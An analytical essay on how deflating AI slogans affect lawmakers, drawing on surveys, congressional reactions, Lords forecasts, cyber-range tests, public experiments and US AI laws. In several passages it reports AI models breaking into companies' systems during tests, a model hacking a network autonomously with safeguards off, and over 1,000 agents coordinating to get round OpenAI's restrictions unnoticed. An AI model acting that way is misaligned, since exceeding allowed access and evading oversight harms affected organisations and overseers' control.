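Slogans that play down AI have not thoroughly convinced the American government, judging by what national security specialists expect. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 people who work on national security, 87% of whom were serving or had served in the US government. Of those surveyed, 63% said that AI systems resembling artificial general intelligence will exist by 2032. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%.

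Their estimates of that risk varied widely, with the middle half running from 15% to 75%. The survey closed on 15 July 2026, six days before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so news of the break-in can't explain the high estimates.

The survey respondents aren't typical of lawmakers. More than 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the project. Only 17%, or about 19 people, had experience in Congress as members, staff or employees of a support agency, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, which ran the survey.

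The LessWrong post *What Washington Says About AGI* covers every member of Congress, but only through public statements. It used one AI model to search for what each member had said about AI and another to score how seriously the member took artificial general intelligence (AGI). Few had said anything that took AGI seriously, and those who had weren't concentrated at either end of the political spectrum. The post describes the scores as noisy and subjective. Members who never mention AGI may also have thought about it and seen no advantage in speaking.

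Members have other worries about AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, a news story reposted on a House member's website, describes a 2026 meeting at which one Democrat was alarmed that federal workers might be giving chatbots sensitive data. A Republican asked about pornographic images made from someone's likeness. Another feared that a model might stop American forces from using lethal force because it had reached a "moral" conclusion. Someone who thinks of AI as autocomplete would be unlikely to have that last fear, since it assumes a fairly capable system.

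More policymakers are also learning about AI by using it. In a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff by the research firm Penta Group, 27% said that AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025 (Axios, *AI use surges among policymakers*, 2026). Penta asked about use, not about what people think AI can do. But someone who uses a chatbot every day has their own evidence to weigh against a slogan. That evidence may be poor, since a model that writes a good briefing might still fail at other work, and the NPR report on Senate offices suggests that many staff can't use the most capable tools.

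### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 members of Congress reacted within days to an alarming claim about AI, providing a rough natural test of whether slogans change what lawmakers believe. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic after four months as a researcher, wrote on X that AI's developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Several current employees supported him, including Evan Hubinger, who wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

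Coxon's sentence was a claim about what his former colleagues believed, not a summary of a research finding. Their replies were good evidence that some of them held that belief, but lawmakers could learn little from the posts about whether it was correct.

By 11 September dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Most were Democrats, but a handful were Republicans, including Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, who wanted a special session on AI. *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, also described more lawmakers asking for new rules because of the warnings.

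A few short posts can get Congress's attention very quickly, which is some evidence that words matter. But the posts came after a summer in which AI models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. More than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies had also signed an open letter warning that development could outrun people's ability to control it. Members who had followed this news may already have been close to speaking out.

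Party and the calendar affected what happened next. Solender reported that the Republican leaders of both chambers gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent. The House had only four more days in session before the November elections, and many Democrats talked about dealing with AI in 2027 if they won a majority.

Other politicians treated the warnings as self-interested. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it': Republicans scoff at apocalyptic AI warnings* (2026), which ran under a headline saying Republicans saw the warnings as a "blatant money grab", described Republicans who distrusted the big AI companies but not the technology. Raw Story is a left-leaning site, and its article didn't measure how common this view was among Republicans. *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reported on 5 October that Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio,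 had accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

It is more reasonable to suspect a company about to sell shares of trying to raise their price than to suspect Coxon, who gave up his stake in Anthropic when he left and so wouldn't profit from a higher price. This is evidence that he is sincere, but it doesn't make his forecast more likely to be right.

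The same warning persuaded some members to demand action and confirmed others in their distrust of the companies. That is roughly what the view based on party and interests would predict, but it doesn't explain everyone. Luna, a Republican, wanted Congress to act at once, while a senior Democrat on a congressional committee was among those who dismissed Coxon. "I think he's wrong," the Democrat told Solender anonymously, adding that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

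The same Democrat supported a proposal for a special committee on AI because its members could learn about the subject and "do that work for me". Anyone who measured alarm in Congress by support for the committee would have counted this lawmaker as alarmed.

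## Did the slogans distort judgments about safety?

A slogan can change what a lawmaker believes without making anyone less safe. To show that it distorted a judgment about safety, a critic has to establish three things. First, the lawmaker would have judged differently without the slogan. Second, the judgment was wrong on the evidence available at the time, since hindsight can make a reasonable judgment look careless. Third, the judgment changed a decision, such as a vote, a budget or a rule about testing.

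Suppose an official cancels a hacking test because a witness said that language models can't plan. The slogan distorted the official's judgment if published research had already described models that could plan. It was still false, but did no damage, if the official would have cancelled the test anyway to save money.

Some of the worst statements in the legislative record have not been shown to influence policymakers. Nobody has shown that the House Science Committee's sentence about "debunked" emergent abilities changed a bill or a grant. Andreessen Horowitz's false claim about the black box problem did not persuade the Lords committee, which wrote the opposite.

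### Forecasts with dates

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee is a better test case because it published forecasts with time limits in February 2024 and gave its reasons for them.

| Danger | Definition | Within three years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | More than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties or £10 billion in damage | Not likely, but possible | No forecast |
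| Existential risk | A global threat to human life | Almost certain not to happen | Highly likely not to happen |

The committee took its thresholds for a catastrophe from the National Risk Register, the government's public assessment of the main dangers to the country. It joined the thresholds for deaths and financial damage with "and/or" in the chapter on risk, but with "and" in the summary. A cyberattack that cost £12 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe under the chapter's definition but not under the summary's. The financial threshold is high in both. The WannaCry attack of 2017 hit 30% of NHS trusts and cost £92 million, less than a hundredth of that threshold.

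The committee described three plausible routes to a catastrophe. A model might help someone release a biological or chemical agent, but that person would still need expertise, materials and probably sophisticated facilities. Later models might make far more destructive hacking tools possible, though recent research suggested that such abilities did not yet exist. A model might also fail suddenly while running a power or water system, and the committee thought it too early to consider using models there. Most of its evidence suggested that catastrophes were less likely within three years. The committee cited submissions from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the government.

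The committee reasoned that no system capable of posing an existential risk yet existed and that experts disagreed about the long term. Besides Blunsom and Russell, it quoted researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, who thought current abilities were "meaningfully different" from those an existential threat would require. It also cited surveys of people in the industry, some of which estimated a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035.

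None of these reasons is a slogan. Earlier in the report, the committee had written that language models are designed around plausibility, a milder version of what Andrulis had said, but it did not use that description to support the forecasts. The closest to a deflating claim is Russell's remark that models could not make and carry out long-term plans, and he did not present this as a permanent limit. Members may still have had the simpler view of the models in mind when they weighed the evidence.

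The forecasts were also defensible given what people knew in early 2024. If AI has to match human intelligence before it can end human control, a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035 implies at most a 10% chance of losing control by then, which is consistent with "highly likely not within the next decade".

It fits less well with the summary, in which the committee called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated". The committee gave no percentages, and it probably wasn't following the standard scale that British intelligence analysts use. On that scale, "highly likely" means roughly 80% to 90%, which would leave a 10% to 20% chance of an existential disaster within ten years, and few people would call it exaggerated to worry about that. But the committee also wrote "remote chance", which means 5% at most on the same scale.

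The three years end in February 2027. By early December 2026 nobody had reported an AI-related event in Britain close to the scale of the committee's catastrophe. This is only weak evidence in the committee's favour. If one forecaster had put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and another at 40%, three years without one would favour the first by a factor of only 1.5 (90% against 60%). Nor would a catastrophe have disproved a forecast of "not likely, but possible".

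The committee's recommendations are stronger evidence that no slogan had reassured it, because members who thought of language models as autocomplete would have had little reason to make them. The committee called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, had confirmed that there were no agreed warning signs for an AI catastrophe like those that exist for pandemics. The committee described this as an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, to publish an assessment of possible routes to catastrophe "as an immediate priority".

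The word "exaggerated" is more likely than the forecasts to have distorted judgments about safety. In the same sentence of the summary, the committee added that such concerns "must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities". A minister who read only the summary would have been more reassured than one who read the chapter. But the committee had other reasons for wanting ministers to focus less narrowly on safety, including Britain's ability to compete in AI, and a critic would still have to identify a decision that the word changed.

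### Hacking ability and harm

The committee's views on cyberattacks are the easiest to check against later evidence, because government testers have since measured AI's hacking ability. The committee thought language models would mostly make existing attacks easier and cheaper in the near term. It wrote that tools for mass-producing destructive cyber weapons "appear limited at present", and cited a security expert, Chris Anley, who said models offered efficiency rather than a dramatic leap. It also warned that the next generation might be much more capable. The government had gone further and judged that AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025.

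The AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into and take over. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours for it. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

By December two newer models had solved a harder range called Zero Energy. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range's designers reviewed the network's security and did not plant a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Twelve attempts are few, but a model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that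 the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

The testers got these results after turning off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public version. No security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. The headline *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gave the time of the fastest run but none of these conditions, though the summary beneath it mentioned the safeguards. An alarming slogan such as "AI can hack any company in five hours" could arise from these results in the same way as Murphy's chemistry claim.

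Even with the caveats, the committee's description of hacking tools in 2024 no longer fits the best models. The National Cyber Security Centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) treats the change as something every organisation has to plan for. But the committee said it was describing the present and that sudden leaps were possible, so the later results don't show that it misjudged the evidence it had. Quoting its sentence in 2026 without the date would be a mistake.

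Harm is a separate matter. It depends on how often attackers try, how often they succeed against real defences and how much damage each success does. The institute's test measured only success, and on a network without active defenders. The record of actual attacks in autumn 2026 looks quite different from the test results:

| Date | What British officials or reporters said about attacks |
|---|---|
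| Late September | Software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks |
| Early November | The centre's chief executive expected an unprecedented rise in incidents, though experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the flaws found |
| Late November | The centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September |

The September entry comes from *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), and the early November entry from *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The third report, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), also explains that the attackers used hacking software designed for security testing, often with cheap models that anyone can download. The centre said that the attackers exploited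 no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack.

That is close to what the committee had predicted. AI was making familiar attacks faster and cheaper, but the damage was still far below the threshold for a catastrophe. This doesn't mean the danger is small. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Many real networks are therefore probably easier to enter than Zero Energy, even if they have defenders.

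### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other concerns

The committee warned that existential risk "must not distract" ministers, repeating a common criticism of alarming slogans. Bender had told Congress that such fears were a distraction. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debates risk, quotes a *Nature* editorial's call to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. If the criticism is right, an accurate warning about the future could distort judgments about the present just by taking up attention.

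Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

The researchers randomly divided each sample into four groups. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with the opening of the story. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those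 outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rating rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If these fears were a distraction, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen in the same group. They mostly didn't:

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Change in the earlier experiment | Change in the third experiment |
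|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they occurred | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

The fall of 0.42 is the only result in the table that supports the distraction claim. Hoes and Gilardi planned to test 69 hypotheses. At the usual cut-off of 5%, about three would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they adjusted for this. After adjustment, the fall had a p-value of 0.051, just above the cut-off, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Of the increases in the table, only the 0.18 remained significant after adjustment.

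People in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, that reading about extinction makes people stop worrying about bias.

The paper's title is firmer than its results. Hoes and Gilardi write in the text that they found no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction, which leaves room for a small or occasional effect. Hoes similarly said in a University of Zurich news release that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. A witness who told lawmakers that "science has shown there is no distraction" would turn a useful result into another slogan. The participants had also read only five headlines, whereas a member of Congress may hear warnings for months.

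A study of the public can't settle what happens in a committee. A survey respondent can rate both dangers highly without having to choose between them, but a committee has limited days, staff and witnesses. If it has time for ten hearings a year and holds three on extinction, seven remain for everything else, however much its members worry about bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human-like, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence about individuals but leaves open the effects on agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites researchers who argue that influential plans for governing AI make documented harms less visible.

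Alarm could also increase the total attention policymakers give to AI. If a frightening warning persuades Congress to hold 20 hearings on AI instead of ten, present harms may get more time than before, even with a smaller share. Fears of extinction don't seem to have distracted the Lords committee. Its report has 16 paragraphs on near-term security risks, 13 on catastrophes and seven on existential risk, then discusses bias and privacy. But nobody knows what the committee would have written without the warnings of 2023. A proper test would compare hearings, staff and spending before and after a burst of warnings, in committees that heard the warnings and in others that didn't.

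### What the laws depend on

A slogan about whether models understand can distort a law only if someone has to answer that question to write or apply it. The main American state laws on advanced AI don't require an answer.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with making a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. This threshold is much lower than the one the Lords used, because California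 was deciding what companies must plan for, while the Lords were ranking national emergencies.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also uses a $500 million revenue threshold, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

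Someone who believes that a language model is a stochastic parrot and someone who believes that it has a mind would agree about which companies these laws cover, because both could check a company's accounts and count the operations in a training run. But they might disagree about whether a company's safety plan adequately addresses the possibility of a model evading control. Slogans could therefore affect how officials enforce the laws.

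Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had set rules, and impose prison sentences of up to 20 years.

| Law or bill | What it covers | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 15 days |
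| New York, RAISE Act | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large developers of advanced models | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| Sanders and Casar, pause | Systems trained with 10^25 operations or more | Stop development until a new department has rules |
| Sanders and Casar, ban | Systems with superhuman or catastrophic abilities | Never build or deploy them |

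*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives the figure for the pause. That figure is a tenth of California's threshold, so the pause would cover more models, but officials would apply both thresholds in the same way. The ban is harder to apply because it depends on what a system can do.

Small changes in the wording of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could decide whether it covers a given model. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Stan describes the bill itself as covering systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Under the summary's wording, a prosecutor could argue that a model like Fable 5.2 was already illegal, since Mollick thinks it nearly matches most experts at most intellectual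 work on a computer. Under the wording Stan describes, the model would have to be better than people, and Epoch's tests of office work would help the defence.

The other half of the ban covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It doesn't mention understanding or consciousness either, but deflating slogans matter more here than for a revenue threshold. An official who accepted Andrulis's statement that language models "cannot reason" might conclude that none of them could plan and that the ban therefore covered nothing, while one who accepted that models "decide" to teach themselves new skills might see banned systems everywhere. The new department would need tests of planning and of resistance to shutdown to apply the ban fairly, but testers can rarely prove that an ability is absent.

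Slogans can also appear in the case for a law whose criteria contain none. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, described AI as "escaping human control and hacking into other companies' systems". The intrusions were real, and the companies had admitted them, but the release omitted that the models had been taking hacking tests at the time. Without that context, a reader might picture software that broke out of an ordinary office computer on its own initiative.

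The release also quoted messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another, including "We should obey collective". Like the Bing conversation that Russell described to the Senate, these messages are weak evidence of what a model was trying to do. The agents' actions are more worrying. According to the release, more than 1,000 agents worked together to get round OpenAI's restrictions, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. A senator could use those facts to defend a pause without quoting any of the messages.

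The case for the bill therefore contains some alarming slogans, but it is also based on documented events and on promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop or pause development they couldn't make safe. The bill has not yet changed any law.

### Lobbying, China and party control

Congress had still done little to restrain AI companies by late September 2026, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Other explanations for this fit the record at least as well as the one that people worried about deflating slogans might give, which is that Congress had heard for years that AI is only autocomplete.

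Cappelletti reports that competition with China is one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions on AI. Politicians who oppose regulation because China might get ahead must think that AI matters a great deal, which is hard to reconcile with slogans that dismiss it as autocomplete. Donald Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that artificial intelligence would be renamed "super intelligence", while resisting calls for more oversight. Hearing that AI is more powerful than he thought would be unlikely to change his position. He had already signed an order in December 2025 to limit state AI rules that his administration considered too burdensome, and Gizmodo reported that he did so in the name of national and economic security.

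Sanders answers the argument about China by comparing AI to nuclear weapons, noting that Ronald Reagan reached a treaty on them with the Soviet Union. The two sides disagree mainly about whether China would keep an agreement and whether America could check, and a better description of language models wouldn't help answer either question.

Lobbying is harder to weigh, because much of it happens in private. The two explanations can overlap, since lobbyists can supply slogans. Andreessen Horowitz's false claim about black boxes, for example, reached the White House in a letter opposing restrictions. The weak rules can't be explained simply as what AI companies wanted, because by September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were all calling for more oversight, and Trump was at odds with them. Their public appeals don't show what their companies asked for in private or whether they would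 support any particular bill. Both are worth checking, because Altman changed his position on licensing between 2023 and 2025.

Party control explains more of the pattern. Cappelletti says the Sanders bill is unlikely to pass a Congress that Republicans control, and reports that members have struggled to agree even on much milder rules. California, New York and Illinois, where Democrats control the legislature and the governor's office, have all passed laws. Legislators in California and New York had read the same headlines and could hear the same slogans as members of Congress, so the slogans alone can't explain the difference. The surveys of local officials and state legislators also support this explanation, because Democrats and Republicans largely agreed about the risks of AI but not about how much to regulate it.

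Party control doesn't explain everything either. Democrats held the Senate and the presidency for two years after ChatGPT's release without passing a federal law on advanced AI, though Republicans held the House for nearly all of that time. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. In September 2026 he ordered officials to speed up work under a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. His party stayed the same, so the contents of the bills and the events of those two years must account for some of the change.

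In Britain, the Lords committee described another reason for delay, unrelated to how language models work. Legislators can act too early, as they did in 1865 with a law that made someone walk in front of each motor car with a red flag. They can also act too late, and the committee pointed out that the seat belt dates from 1885 but Britain did not make drivers wear one until 1983. A minister who fears acting too early may put off a law on AI even while believing every warning about it.
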